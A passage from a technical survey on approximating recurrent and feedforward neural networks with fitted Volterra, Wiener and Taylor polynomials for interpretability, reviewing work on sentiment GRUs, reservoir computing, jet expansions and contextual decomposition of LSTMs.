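All three fit the first half almost perfectly, but the ordinary signature fails beyond it, probably because it approximates decay with powers of time, which diverge outside the range of the training data. The process's true kernel gives older inputs slightly more weight. An exponential kernel may still work well because the process reverts toward zero, so its response to old noise fades.

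The second experiment used daily prices to forecast the volatility of the S&P 500. With 240 days of history, the Volterra signature explained 65 percent of the variance in the next day's volatility, compared with 47 percent for the ordinary signature and 60 percent for a standard model that uses past volatility. With 20 days of history, all three were within a percentage point of each other. For forecasts five days ahead, the ordinary signature did better than the Volterra signature for five of the six history lengths reported. In a third experiment, which tested time series classification, the Volterra signature did better than the ordinary one on seven of ten datasets and worse on two.

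None of these experiments involved a trained recurrent network, and the coefficients came from regression on data. The volatility model used three coordinates up to level three, so it had only 40 coefficients, including the constant. A person could inspect them all, but Hager and colleagues report the fitted memory kernel and forecast accuracy, not the coefficients.

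## Polynomials fitted to data instead of derivatives

A Taylor coefficient describes how a network responds to very small deviations from one operating point. One can instead fit the coefficients by minimising the polynomial's average error over the inputs the network receives. The fitted coefficients then describe the network's response across the whole distribution of inputs.

Take a single tanh whose preactivation follows a standard normal distribution. The line with the smallest average squared error has a slope of about 0.61, whereas the Taylor slope is 1. The Taylor slope is right only near zero, and a standard normal variable is often far enough from zero for the tanh to flatten. About 12 percent of its values even lie beyond $\pm\pi/2$, where the Taylor series diverges. The root-mean-square errors of the two kinds of polynomial are:

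| Highest order | Taylor polynomial | Fitted polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 3.26 | 0.04 |

The root-mean-square size of the tanh itself is 0.63, so the third-order Taylor polynomial is worse than always predicting zero.

### The Wiener series

The easiest way to find the fitted polynomials is with Hermite polynomials. The first three are

$$He_1(a) = a, \qquad He_2(a) = a^2 - 1, \qquad He_3(a) = a^3 - 3a.$$

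The product of any two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero over a standard normal variable. One can therefore fit each coefficient without knowing the others:

$$c_n = \frac{1}{n!}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\tanh(a)\,He_n(a)\big] = \frac{1}{n!}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\tanh^{(n)}(a)\big].$$

The second equality follows from integration by parts. A Hermite coefficient is therefore a Taylor coefficient with the derivative averaged over the distribution instead of evaluated at zero. For tanh, $c_1 = 0.606$, $c_3 = -0.061$ and $c_5 = 0.006$, and the even coefficients are zero.

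The Wiener series does the same for systems with memory. Its input is Gaussian white noise, meaning independent normal values with mean zero and some variance $\sigma^2$. Each Wiener term is a Volterra term with lower-order corrections that make it uncorrelated with all the others. The second- and third-order terms are

$$G_2 = \sum_{i,j} k_2(i,j)\,x_{t-i}x_{t-j} - \sigma^2\sum_i k_2(i,i),$$

$$G_3 = \sum_{i,j,l} k_3(i,j,l)\,x_{t-i}x_{t-j}x_{t-l} - 3\sigma^2\sum_{i,j} k_3(i,j,j)\,x_{t-i}.$$

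Kernels fitted to data generally differ from the Taylor kernels. Franz and Schölkopf (2006), in *A Unifying View of Wiener and Volterra Theory and Polynomial Kernel Regression*, review the properties of the Wiener series. For Gaussian white noise input, the series truncated at any order has the smallest mean squared error of all Volterra series of that order. It can represent any system whose output has a finite mean square under this input, which in practice excludes systems that diverge or have infinite memory.

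This removes the radius problem, because the output of a tanh network is always bounded. The Volterra series of the unbiased unit with $w = 0.8$ fails for steady inputs above 0.064, but the unit has a Wiener series for white noise of any strength. Even the latching unit with $w = 1.5$ has one, since a large enough burst of noise will eventually set its state regardless of what came before. If the noise is weak, such a burst can take a very long time to occur, so the series needs very long lags.

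The guarantee is also weaker, because it covers only the average error. A truncated Wiener series can be badly wrong for inputs that the noise rarely produces, whereas the fading-memory theorem provides a polynomial that is accurate for every allowed input.

### What fitted coefficients absorb

The slope of the best linear fit to tanh depends on the spread of the preactivation. It is 0.83 when the standard deviation is 0.5, 0.61 when it is 1, and 0.36 when it is 2.

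The slope also depends on which other terms are in the polynomial. For a standard normal preactivation, the coefficient of $a$ is 0.61 in the best linear fit, 0.79 in the best cubic and 0.87 in the best fifth-order polynomial. The Hermite coefficients stay the same, but $He_3$ and $He_5$ contain multiples of $a$, so adding them changes the coefficient of $a$. Without the cubic term, the linear term includes the part of the cubic effect that a linear function can fit on average.

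The absorbed part can be as large as the direct effect. For the polynomial $a - a^3/3$, whose slope at rest is 1, the best linear fit under a standard normal input has slope zero.

In a recurrence, the fitted linear coefficients also include effects of interactions between inputs. The third-order expansion of the one-unit network with $w = 0.5$ contains the terms $0.5\,x_1$ and $-0.5\,x_1x_2^2$. If both inputs are independent normal variables with a standard deviation of 0.3, the best linear coefficient of $x_1$ is 0.40 instead of 0.5. Just under half of the difference comes from the interaction with $x_2$, and the rest comes from the cube of $x_1$. The fitted coefficient combines the effect of the direct path with the average effect of several trees, so it does not measure the strength of a path. Similarly, the matrices that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo fitted to a trained GRU depend on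 their sample of states.

A fitted series is therefore a good summary of what a network does on familiar data, but it is less reliable for predicting the result of an intervention, because interventions often move the preactivations outside their usual range.

### Estimating kernels from recordings

The classical way to measure Wiener kernels is cross-correlation, which Lee and Schetzen introduced in 1965. One feeds the system white noise, subtracts the lower-order terms from the output, multiplies the remainder by delayed copies of the input, and averages over time:

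$$k_n(i_1,\dots,i_n) = \frac{1}{n!\,\sigma^{2n}}\;\overline{\Big(y_t - \sum_{l<n} G_l\Big)\,x_{t-i_1}\cdots x_{t-i_n}}.$$

According to Franz and Schölkopf, this usually takes tens of thousands of samples and works only for Gaussian noise. Each distinct kernel entry also needs its own measurement.

Ordinary regression works with any input and needs far less data, but it has to solve for every monomial at once. Franz and Schölkopf avoid this with polynomial kernel regression, which predicts the output for an input window $x$ as

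$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_j\,\big(1 + x_j \cdot x\big)^p,$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the training examples. Multiplying out the power gives every monomial up to order $p$, but the fit has only $N$ unknowns, one for each example. As with the exponential kernel of Wan and colleagues, one can recover any chosen Volterra coefficient from the weights $\alpha_j$ afterwards.

In one test, Franz and Schölkopf predicted the brightness of a pixel on a computer monitor from the signal for that pixel and the ones before it. Cross-correlation with 1,000 examples was less accurate than regression with far fewer. The kernel with infinitely many orders did consistently worse than the finite polynomials, even though it can represent more functions.

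A second test used a system that takes a weighted sum over an image patch of 16 by 16 pixels and raises it to the fifth power. The fifth-order kernel has roughly 9.5 billion independent terms. Franz and Schölkopf recovered a recognisable picture of the 256 weights from 2,500 noisy examples, without listing the coefficients, by looking for a single pattern $z$ such that $(z \cdot x)^5$ matched the fitted fifth-order term. The method is attractive for interpretation, but the test system had only one such pattern, and a recurrent network would probably need many.

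A fitted model can predict well even when some of its coefficients are less accurate. Wan and colleagues tested their method on a system with three lags and inputs between 0 and 0.1. The mean squared prediction error was about $10^{-11}$. The first-order kernel was correct to within 0.1 percent, but the second-order entries were off by up to 5 percent. They had also chosen one of the method's settings by comparing the result with the true kernels, which is impossible for an unknown system.

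### Reading kernels from a feedforward network

Another approach is to train a small neural network on the recordings and calculate the kernels from its weights. Wray and Green (1994), in *Calculation of the Volterra kernels of non-linear dynamic systems*, use a feedforward network with one hidden layer, whose inputs are the present and past values of the signal. If hidden unit $i$ has the bias $b_i$, the output weight $c_i$ and the weight $w_{v,i}$ for the input at lag $v$, the kernels are

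$$k_n(v_1,\dots,v_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} c_i\,a_{n,i}\,w_{v_1,i}\cdots w_{v_n,i}, \qquad a_{n,i} = \frac{\tanh^{(n)}(b_i)}{n!}.$$

For example, a hidden unit with a bias of 0.5, an output weight of 1, and weights of 1 and 0.5 for the two latest inputs contributes 0.79 and 0.39 to their first-order coefficients and −0.36 to the coefficient of their product.

Wray and Green first considered expanding tanh at zero and then shifting the polynomial by the bias. The series for the shifted coefficients diverges when the bias exceeds $\pi/2$ in absolute value, but expanding tanh at the bias itself avoids this.

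They tested the method on a linear filter followed by a squarer, which has only a second-order kernel. The extracted kernel was much more accurate than one from an established matrix-inversion method, and it predicted responses to new inputs better.

The formula is much simpler than the one for a recurrence because all inputs are combined once, in a single layer. Each hidden unit contributes an outer product of copies of its weight vector, so a network with ten hidden units has kernels of rank at most ten at every order. For recurrent networks, *Volterra-Wiener characterization of a recurrent neural network*, by Hakim, Kaufman and colleagues, gives a recursive formula.

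One could use Wray and Green's method on a recurrent network by training a feedforward network to imitate it. But the kernels are then derivatives of the feedforward network at zero input, and these can be wrong if the training data contain few small inputs. The feedforward network's hidden units also need not correspond to any units of the recurrent network, so the trees that distinguish one mechanism from another are lost.

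### Next-generation reservoir computing

A recurrent network may be unnecessary if a short polynomial predicts well enough. In *Next Generation Reservoir Computing*, Gauthier, Bollt and colleagues (2021) forecast signals by replacing the random recurrent network in a reservoir computer, a type of model that includes echo state networks, with recent values of the signal and their products. This makes the model a truncated Volterra series. They fit its coefficients by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients.

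They tested it on the Lorenz system. The model used the values of the system's three variables at two successive moments, which gives six linear terms and 21 quadratic ones, or 28 with the constant. Training on 400 time points took less than 10 milliseconds. The model then used its own predictions as input, and stayed close to the true path for about five Lyapunov times, or some 220 steps. A small error grows by a factor of about 2.7 in one Lyapunov time. The model's accuracy was comparable to that of optimised reservoirs with hundreds or thousands of units.

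The second test directly compares fitted and Taylor coefficients, using an electronic circuit whose equations contain a hyperbolic sine. The voltages are sometimes large enough that replacing the hyperbolic sine with a truncated Taylor series substantially changes the predicted behaviour. A fitted model with six linear and 56 cubic terms forecast the circuit about as well as the first model forecast the Lorenz system. The Taylor series of the hyperbolic sine converges everywhere, so a truncated Taylor series can be inadequate even when the radius of convergence is infinite.

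The model's coefficients are hard to read, although Gauthier and colleagues describe the method as interpretable. The Lorenz equations have seven terms, while the model has 84 coefficients. Many of the large coefficients do not correspond to anything in the equations because the model learns the change over a whole time step, which mixes the terms.

The method also does not explain a trained tanh network. The proof that it is equivalent to a reservoir computer covers only reservoirs with linear units and a polynomial output. Martínez-Peña and Orús expect that some truncated Volterra model can always predict as well as an echo state network. Even if they are right, predicting as well as the network would not explain the network's internal steps.

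Later work has made these models more powerful but no easier to interpret. *Infinite-dimensional next-generation reservoir computing* (2024) shows that the method is a special case of polynomial kernel regression and extends it to all past lags and all orders. For noisy data, *Adaptive Nonlinear Vector Autoregression* (2025) replaces the quadratic terms with a small trained network, so the model no longer has an explicit list of products. *Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (2026) points out that polynomial terms built from the same recent values are statistically dependent. When two terms almost always rise and fall together, the data cannot determine how to divide the effect between them.

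### Quadratic approximations of feedforward layers

The feedforward layers of transformers are a natural place to try fitted polynomials on modern networks, since Elhage and colleagues had the most trouble interpreting them. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives the best polynomial for such a layer directly from its weights, assuming Gaussian inputs.

For a layer $W_2\,\phi(W_1x + b_1) + b_2$, the best linear approximation has the matrix

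$$W_2\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi'(a)]\big)\,W_1, \qquad a = W_1x + b_1.$$

The fitted linear term is the layer's Jacobian with each unit's slope replaced by its average, which is 0.61 for an unbiased tanh unit with a preactivation variance of 1. The method needs only the mean and covariance of the inputs, and it works for activations that have no useful Taylor series. For example, the best quadratic approximation to a ReLU under a standard normal input is $0.20 + 0.5a + 0.20a^2$.

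Belrose and Rigg trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. At the end of training, quadratic approximations explained more than 95 percent of the variance in the outputs. Between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, the linear approximation became much worse, while the quadratic one stayed about as accurate as before. Belrose and Rigg conclude that the networks were mostly learning pairwise effects during this period.

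Part of the 95 percent may come from the shape of the ReLU. For a single ReLU with a standard normal preactivation, the best quadratic explains 97 percent of the variance. Belrose and Rigg also measured the fit on data sampled from a mixture of Gaussians that imitates MNIST.

Their intervention is stronger evidence. They calculated which directions in the images the linear approximation relied on most and removed them from all test images. Removing four of the 784 directions reduced the original network's accuracy to below 50 percent. Removing ten left it little better than guessing, although people could still read the digits. The approximation therefore relied on features that the network also needed.

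Belrose and Rigg did not test the method on a transformer, and they consider order two the practical limit. Even for MNIST, an exact quadratic fit would have required a matrix with almost 100 billion entries, so they started from the solution for standard normal inputs and improved it by training. An alternative is to make the layers quadratic from the start. They note that earlier work found that transformers with purely quadratic layers perform about as well as ordinary ones.

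In *Agnostic eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Method Based on Volterra Series*, Contreras and Bocklitz fit polynomials to whole classifiers, including transformer-based ones. They train a stack of three second-order Volterra layers to reproduce a classifier's outputs, then use the stack to highlight the parts of an input that matter. They advise against trusting the explanation for any input where the approximation is inaccurate. Checking the approximation's accuracy on each input would also be useful for a truncated series of a recurrent network.

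### Jet expansions of whole transformers

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, return to Taylor polynomials, but expand them around several points at once. Each block of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream. If $u$ is the embedded input and $v$ is the output of the first block, the second block computes $\gamma_2(u+v)$. To separate the contributions of $u$ and $v$, Chen and colleagues write

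$$\gamma_2(u+v) \approx w_1\,J^k_u\gamma_2(u+v) + w_2\,J^k_v\gamma_2(u+v), \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1,$$

where $J^k_u\gamma_2$ is the Taylor polynomial of order $k$ around $u$. A jet is a polynomial of this kind, and because its centre can depend on the input, one expansion covers all inputs. Repeating the step for every block splits a network with $L$ blocks into $2^L$ paths. With $k = 0$, the method includes the logit lens, an existing technique that converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer directly into a prediction.

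They compared the outputs of such expansions with those of several GPT models on 100 sentences. The average cosine similarity was often close to 1, though it varied with the model and the order. In an example with GPT-Neo 2.7B and $k=1$, the expansion gave the same most likely token as the model at every position shown. These results are encouraging, but cosine similarity ignores the size of the outputs, and two sets of scores with high cosine similarity can still rank the top tokens differently. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ can also be tuned separately for each input, so the expansion is partly a fit.

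Chen and colleagues also used paths to guess what individual components do, and then removed those components. The relevant scores always fell. The drop was almost 12 for a feedforward layer in Llama-2-7B, but only 0.0001 to 0.16 for four attention heads in OLMo-7B.

Raising the order does not necessarily make the expansion more accurate, because the actual input $u + v$ differs from the expansion point $u$ by $v$, which need not be small. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their expansions as a way of rewriting the network, with a remainder that one has to measure, rather than as approximations in a strict sense.

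### Why a recurrence is harder to fit

A feedforward layer applies its nonlinearity once, and its inputs do not depend on its own earlier outputs. One can record these inputs, fit a polynomial to the nonlinearity on them and measure the error. A polynomial that replaces the update of a recurrent network receives its own output as part of its next input, so it soon receives states that were not in the data used to fit it.

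A polynomial with a small one-step error can still have a large free-running error. For example, suppose the best cubic for a standard normal preactivation, $0.788a - 0.061a^3$, replaces the tanh in the unit with $w = 0.8$, and one unusually large input produces a preactivation of 6. Even if all later inputs are zero, the next three states are about −8.4, 12.9 and −58, while the true unit's state stays between −1 and 1. In a feedforward layer, the same outlier would cause only one bad output.

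A linear fit cannot diverge in this unit, but it can misestimate how long an input's effect lasts. If noise keeps the preactivation roughly standard normal, the fitted slope of 0.61 implies that the effect shrinks by a factor of 0.48 per step. When the noise stops and the unit settles near zero, the true factor is 0.8. After five steps, the linear model retains 3 percent of a small disturbance, while the unit retains 33 percent.

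Belrose and Rigg's formulas also become less exact after the first step. Even if the external inputs are Gaussian, the tanh makes the state non-Gaussian, so the next preactivation is non-Gaussian too.

Fitting one polynomial to the whole input history avoids the feedback. But a third-order polynomial over 100 lags again has 176,851 monomials and, like the polynomial in the fading-memory theorem, does not represent the network's individual steps.

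## What first- and second-order truncations explain in trained networks

A truncated update can be tested one step at a time or free-running. A one-step test gives the truncation the network's true previous state at every step and compares its next state with the network's. A free-running test gives it only the inputs, so it computes each new state from its own earlier states and its errors carry forward. A truncation has to pass the free-running test to replace the network.

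### How one-step errors add up

Let $f$ be the network's update, $\hat f$ the truncated one, and $\hat h_t$ the state of the truncation when it runs freely. The difference between the two states has two parts:

$$\hat h_t - h_t = \big[\hat f(\hat h_{t-1}, x_t) - \hat f(h_{t-1}, x_t)\big] + \big[\hat f(h_{t-1}, x_t) - f(h_{t-1}, x_t)\big].$$

The second bracket is the one-step error. Suppose its size is never more than $r$, and suppose the truncated update never stretches the difference between two states by more than a factor $c$. Then the size $e_t$ of the free-running error satisfies

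$$e_t \le c\,e_{t-1} + r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_t \le r\,(1 + c + c^2 + \dots + c^{t-1})$$

if both start from the same state. When $c$ is below 1, the bound levels off at $r/(1-c)$. When $c$ is 1, it grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, and when $c$ is larger it grows exponentially. For a one-step error of 0.01, the bounds are:

| Stretching factor $c$ | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
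|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.95 | 0.080 | 0.185 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 2.00 |
| 1.02 | 0.109 | 0.846 | 25.7 |

The states of a tanh network lie between −1 and 1, so a bound of 2 guarantees nothing.

These are worst cases, because positive and negative errors can cancel. They do not cancel in the one-unit network with $w = 0.8$ and a steady input of 0.1. If we treat the input exactly and expand the state to first order, the one-step error at the settled state of 0.391 is 0.018, or about 5 percent. The free-running truncation settles at 0.479, which is 23 percent too high. This steady-state error is exactly $r/(1-c)$, where $r$ is the one-step error and $c = 0.79$.

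A network that stores a continuous value, for example along a line attractor, needs a $c$ of about 1. It can still be accurate for a long time if $r$ is tiny. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) tested how well language models can build, change and analyse small networks by working directly with their weights. In one task, GPT-6-Astra had to rewrite counting networks as GRUs that gave the same outputs for up to about a million steps. A count stored in a single saturating unit drifts because the unit is slightly nonlinear even for small values. In three cases, the model built GRUs that kept several copies of the count, each scaled down by a different factor, and combined them in proportions that made the errors cancel.

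If a network stores the number 10 as $\tanh(0.1)$ and again as $\tanh(0.2)$, undoing the scaling gives 9.967 and 9.869. Four thirds of the first minus one third of the second is 9.9995, because the cubic terms in the Taylor series of tanh cancel. Astra solved all 40 instances of the task, using five different designs. But a program wrote the original counting networks, and a trained network need not contain such a cancellation.

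Errors behave differently when a network stores one of a few separate values. For example, the latching unit with $w = 1.5$ rests at 0.859 or −0.859. A first-order truncation around zero multiplies the state by 1.5 at every step, so it grows without limit. A third-order truncation of the update, $a - a^3/3$, has stable resting states at ±0.667, so it can also latch, but it switches at the wrong pulse size. A pulse of 1.2 moves it permanently to the upper state, while the true unit returns to the lower one, and the two stay 1.53 apart. A pulse of 1.4 switches both, and the error settles at 0.19.

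In Anselmi (2026), *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, a two-unit tanh network learns to add binary numbers one pair of digits at a time, so it has to remember the carry. Its states fall into separate regions, and each step maps these regions into their own interiors with a margin. Anselmi proves that such networks add numbers of any length without error. A truncation whose one-step error is smaller than the margin would too.

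Yet no low-order series in the digits could describe this network. If the digits are $a_t$ and $b_t$, the carry is

$$c_t = a_t b_t + (a_t + b_t - 2a_t b_t)\,c_{t-1},$$

so a carry that passes through $k$ further positions contributes products of at least $k+2$ digits. The simplest exact description is a table that gives the next carry and the output digit for each carry and pair of digits. This is a finite-state machine like those that early researchers extracted from recurrent networks, which Barez and colleagues list as an alternative to circuits.

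### First order: one term for each run of words

Sun and Lu's truncated update, $\hat h_t = g(x_t) + A(x_t)\,\hat h_{t-1}$, keeps the present input exact and the state to first order. For a plain tanh network without biases, also called an Elman network, $g(x) = \tanh(Ux)$ and $A(x) = \mathrm{diag}(\tanh'(Ux))\,W$. Substituting the update into itself back to a zero starting state gives

$$\hat h_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} A(x_t)\,A(x_{t-1})\cdots A(x_{i+1})\;g(x_i).$$

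After "not very good", the state is

$$g(\text{good}) + A(\text{good})\,g(\text{very}) + A(\text{good})\,A(\text{very})\,g(\text{not}).$$

After $t$ words there are $t$ terms, one for each run of consecutive words (n-gram) that ends at the current word. A linear recurrence also has $t$ terms, but here each term depends on every word in its run, so "not" can have a different effect before "good" than before "bad".

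In the tree representation, the expansion allows at most one branch from the past at each merge. For two steps of the unbiased unit, it keeps the interaction $-w\,x_1x_2^2$ but drops $-w^2x_1^2x_2$ because that term contains two factors of the state.

For a GRU without biases, evaluating the update and its recurrent Jacobian at a zero previous state gives

$$g(x) = z \odot \tilde h, \qquad A(x) = \mathrm{diag}(1-z) + \mathrm{diag}\big(\tilde h \odot \sigma'(U_z x)\big)W_z + \mathrm{diag}\big(z \odot \tanh'(Ux)\big)\,W\,\mathrm{diag}(r),$$

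where the gates $z = \sigma(U_z x)$ and $r = \sigma(U_r x)$ and the candidate $\tilde h = \tanh(Ux)$ depend only on the present word. Sun and Lu use a slightly different GRU, with the reset gate after the multiplication by $W$, but the structure is the same.

The middle part of $A(x)$ is well suited to negation because its sign changes with the candidate's. Suppose "good" gives a unit the candidate 0.762, "bad" gives it −0.762, and "not" leaves a state that lowers the unit's update gate. The middle part then contributes a term with the opposite sign to the next word's candidate. An Elman network has no such part and needs several units that saturate for different words.

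The truncation can also exaggerate negation. Suppose the unit starts at zero, the gate's preactivation is 0 for the adjective alone, and "not" lowers it by 3. The truncation replaces the gate with $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14(-3) = -0.25$, so "good" moves the unit to −0.19. The true gate is 0.047, so the unit moves to 0.036. The truncation therefore reverses the sign of an update that the GRU only shrinks to nearly zero. A real reversal would have to come from other units or from the unit's earlier state.

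Sun and Lu tested negation with networks trained on movie-review phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They placed "not" before 73 positive and 47 negative adjectives and used the network's output weights to turn the corresponding vectors into positive or negative scores. In the GRU and the LSTM, the term for "not" plus an adjective usually had the opposite sign to the term for the adjective alone. The truncated form of the Elman network failed to reverse negative adjectives. Sun and Lu attribute this to its simpler $A(x)$, an explanation consistent with the algebra above.

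The scores come from the truncated terms, so they do not show whether the GRU itself reverses sentiment as strongly. On a version of the data with five grades of sentiment, the models initially did much worse with the intensifier "very" than with "not", which occurred more than twice as often in the training set. When Sun and Lu trained the truncated models on the average over all positions in the text, "very" generally strengthened an adjective and "not" weakened it.

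They also measured the one-step error directly, as the distance between the true and predicted states divided by the size of the true state. Weight decay is a penalty that keeps weights small during training, and the error depended strongly on it:

| Network | Weak weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Elman | 26.2% | 17.1% |
| GRU | 21.7% | 15.1% |
| LSTM | 46.6% | 33.3% |

The LSTM may do worst because its memory cell can grow beyond 1, while the expansion assumes a state near zero. Even 15 percent is a large error for a single step. If the truncated GRU multiplied differences by 0.8 at each step and its states kept roughly the same size, the bound on the free-running error would be 75 percent. Sun and Lu warn that the accumulated errors can be large, particularly for the LSTM, and that the first-order approximation cannot fully replace the networks.

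### Why a good perplexity is weak evidence

In language modelling, the truncated form almost matches the full network. Sun and Lu trained both on three collections of text, and also trained a version that keeps only the term for the longest run of words. Their perplexities were:

| Model | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 110.1 | 136.8 | 113.3 |
| Truncated GRU | 111.1 | 140.2 | 115.2 |
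| Longest run only, GRU | 138.8 | 160.0 | did not converge |
| LSTM | 109.8 | 140.4 | 112.4 |
| Truncated LSTM | 113.2 | 142.5 | 112.6 |
| Longest run only, LSTM | 117.0 | 145.7 | did not converge |

Sun and Lu trained the truncated models from scratch instead of removing the higher-order terms from a trained GRU and measuring the resulting perplexity. A truncated model can therefore reach a perplexity similar to the GRU's with quite different weights. The difference of 1.0 on the Penn Treebank reflects what the truncated form can learn, but it doesn't measure how faithfully the truncation describes the GRU or establish that the GRU's higher-order terms hardly matter.

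On long IMDB film reviews, the truncated GRU classified 89.6 percent correctly and the full GRU 87.2 percent, so the truncation does not reproduce the full GRU's outputs. At identifying the relation between two nouns in a sentence, the truncated GRU was somewhat worse, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of 59.7 instead of 62.2. The version with only the longest run scored 50.2 percent on IMDB, about chance, so the sum over shorter runs is essential for long texts.

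The retrained model is a recurrence linear in its state, like Mamba2, and each of its $t$ terms is exact. Anyone who needs a readable model could train this one instead of a GRU and avoid truncation error, at least on tasks where it performs as well.

### Second order: how "not" changes the next word

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo studied why a GRU classifies Yelp reviews as positive or negative more accurately than a bag-of-words model, which gives each word a fixed score and adds up the scores. Shuffling the words of the test reviews lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4 percentage points, to roughly the level of the bag-of-words model, so its advantage depended on word order.

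In one experiment, a GRU was trained on an artificial language with known rules. Words had values from −2 to 2, "extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the sign of the next four. The network had to keep a running total, which it stored as a position along a line attractor. Each modifier moved the state off the line, to a place where the input Jacobian was different, and the state returned when the modifier's effect ended. A linear expansion in the next word, taken at the state the modifier had produced, matched the effect of the full update on the output to about 92 percent.

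The rules of this language also show where a second-order series stops working. Let $v$ be the value of a word, let $n$ be 1 if "not" applies to it, and let $e$ be 1 if "extremely" does. The word then contributes

$$v(1-2n)(1+e) = v - 2nv + ev - 2nev.$$

The second-order truncation is exact for "not good" and "extremely good". For "not extremely good", with $v = 1$, it gives $1 - 2 + 1 = 0$ instead of −2, because it omits the term $-2nev$, which multiplies three inputs.

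Nobody had specified which words were modifiers in the Yelp network, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the input Jacobian. The words with large changes included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also "zero", "two" and "poisoning". Two directions accounted for 96 percent of the variance in the states that followed these words. Deflections along the two directions faded over about 2.6 and 4.3 words on average, so a modifier mostly affects the words just after it. The resulting change to the total persists along the line attractor.

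Their summary of the effect on the next word is

$$J^{\mathrm{inp}}(h^{\mathrm{mod}}) \approx J^{\mathrm{inp}}(h^*) + \sum_{p=1}^{P} \big((h^{\mathrm{mod}} - h^*)\cdot m_p\big)\,M_p,$$

where $h^*$ is a point on the line attractor, $h^{\mathrm{mod}}$ is the state just after the modifier, and the vectors $m_p$ and matrices $M_p$ are the same for all modifiers. The dot product measures how far the state has moved in a particular direction, and $M_p$ determines what this does to each possible next word. Each added term has the form of the mixed second-order Taylor term.

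One such term captured 83 percent of the variation in the input Jacobian across the modifiers, two captured 96 percent, and three 98 percent. This is the best evidence so far that the interactions in a trained network can be few and simple. However, these terms come from a regression rather than from the weights, and the regression used the Jacobians of these same words at a single fixed point $h^*$.

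The ablation is a stronger test because it changes the network itself. At every step, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the hidden state's component in a three-dimensional subspace of modifier directions. The responses to "not awesome" and "extremely awesome" then became almost the same as the response to "awesome", and accuracy on the test reviews fell to about the level for shuffled words. Removing a random three-dimensional subspace had a negligible effect. The formula predicts this result, since the added terms vanish when the dot products are zero, but so do many other formulas with the same three directions. Testing the matrices would require running the GRU on the fitted formula or predicting the outcome of a partial ablation.

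Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then built a simpler classifier from these findings. They gave each of 400 modifiers a strength $\alpha$ and a fading time $\tau$, and gave every word extra weights that apply only after a modifier. The score of a review is then roughly

$$b + \sum_t \beta(x_t) + \sum_{s<t} \alpha(x_s)\,e^{-(t-s)/\tau(x_s)}\,\beta_{\mathrm{mod}}(x_t),$$

where $\beta_{\mathrm{mod}}$ is the total of a word's extra weights. This is a second-order Volterra series for one-hot words. An unrestricted series would need 36 million coefficients for each distance between a modifier and a later word in their vocabulary of 90,000. Here the exponential replaces a separate table for each distance, and every remaining number belongs to a single word.

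They also added weights for words near the beginning or end of a review, which the GRU emphasised. At the beginning, the GRU's learned starting state acts like an intensifier. At the end, recent words count for more because their effect on the output starts out large and takes about 50 words to settle. The results on test reviews were:

| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 89.47% |
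| With beginning and end weights | 94.37% | 89.60% |
| With modifiers | 95.40% | 90.68% |
| With both | 95.63% | 90.75% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 91.59% |
| Plain tanh network | 92.96% | 89.55% |

On Yelp, the full second-order model recovers about 90 percent of the GRU's advantage over the bag of words. Its weights come from training on the labels, as with Sun and Lu's language models. The GRU misclassifies 4.16 percent of the reviews and the second-order model 4.37 percent, so despite their similar accuracy, the two could disagree on up to 8.5 percent of them. On IMDB, the second-order model is more accurate than the GRU, so its accuracy there has little to do with how the GRU works.

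In the plain tanh network, "not" hardly changed the effect of the next word, so there were almost no interactions to explain. On Yelp, this network did worse than a bag of words. A tanh network can in theory implement the same mechanism, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect that such networks are hard to train. The success of the second-order description is therefore a result about gated networks, whose architecture directly includes products between the state and the input.

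### Splitting an LSTM's output without derivatives

A Taylor truncation sorts contributions by order. One can instead sort them by which words they come from. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, do this for LSTMs with a method called contextual decomposition. They choose a phrase and write the hidden state at every step as an exact sum,

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t,$$

where $\beta_t$ is the contribution of the phrase and $\gamma_t$ is everything that involves other words. The output weights then convert the final $\beta_t$ into a score for the phrase.

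An LSTM updates a memory cell $c_t$ with three gates:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

The forget gate $f_t$, input gate $i_t$ and output gate $o_t$ are sigmoids, and the candidate $\tilde c_t$ is a tanh, each applied to a weighted sum of the previous state and the present input. To split such a function of a sum, Murdoch and colleagues average over the orders in which one could add the parts. With two parts, the share of the first is

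$$\tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1+y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big].$$

This is the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a joint result among the contributors. In the first unit of the two-unit network from the beginning, the input at step one contributes 0.238 alone and 0.084 when the second input is present, so its share is the average, 0.161. The second input's share is 0.685, and the two shares add up to the true state of 0.846. The method uses no derivatives, so it has no radius of convergence.

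After this step, each gate is a sum of parts, and multiplying out the sums gives products of those parts. A product of two parts from the phrase goes into $\beta$, and a product of one part from the phrase and one from elsewhere goes into $\gamma$. To measure negation, Murdoch and colleagues subtract the scores of the individual words, such as "not" and "good", from the score of the whole phrase, "not good". The remainder includes interactions of every order within the phrase, not only pairwise ones.

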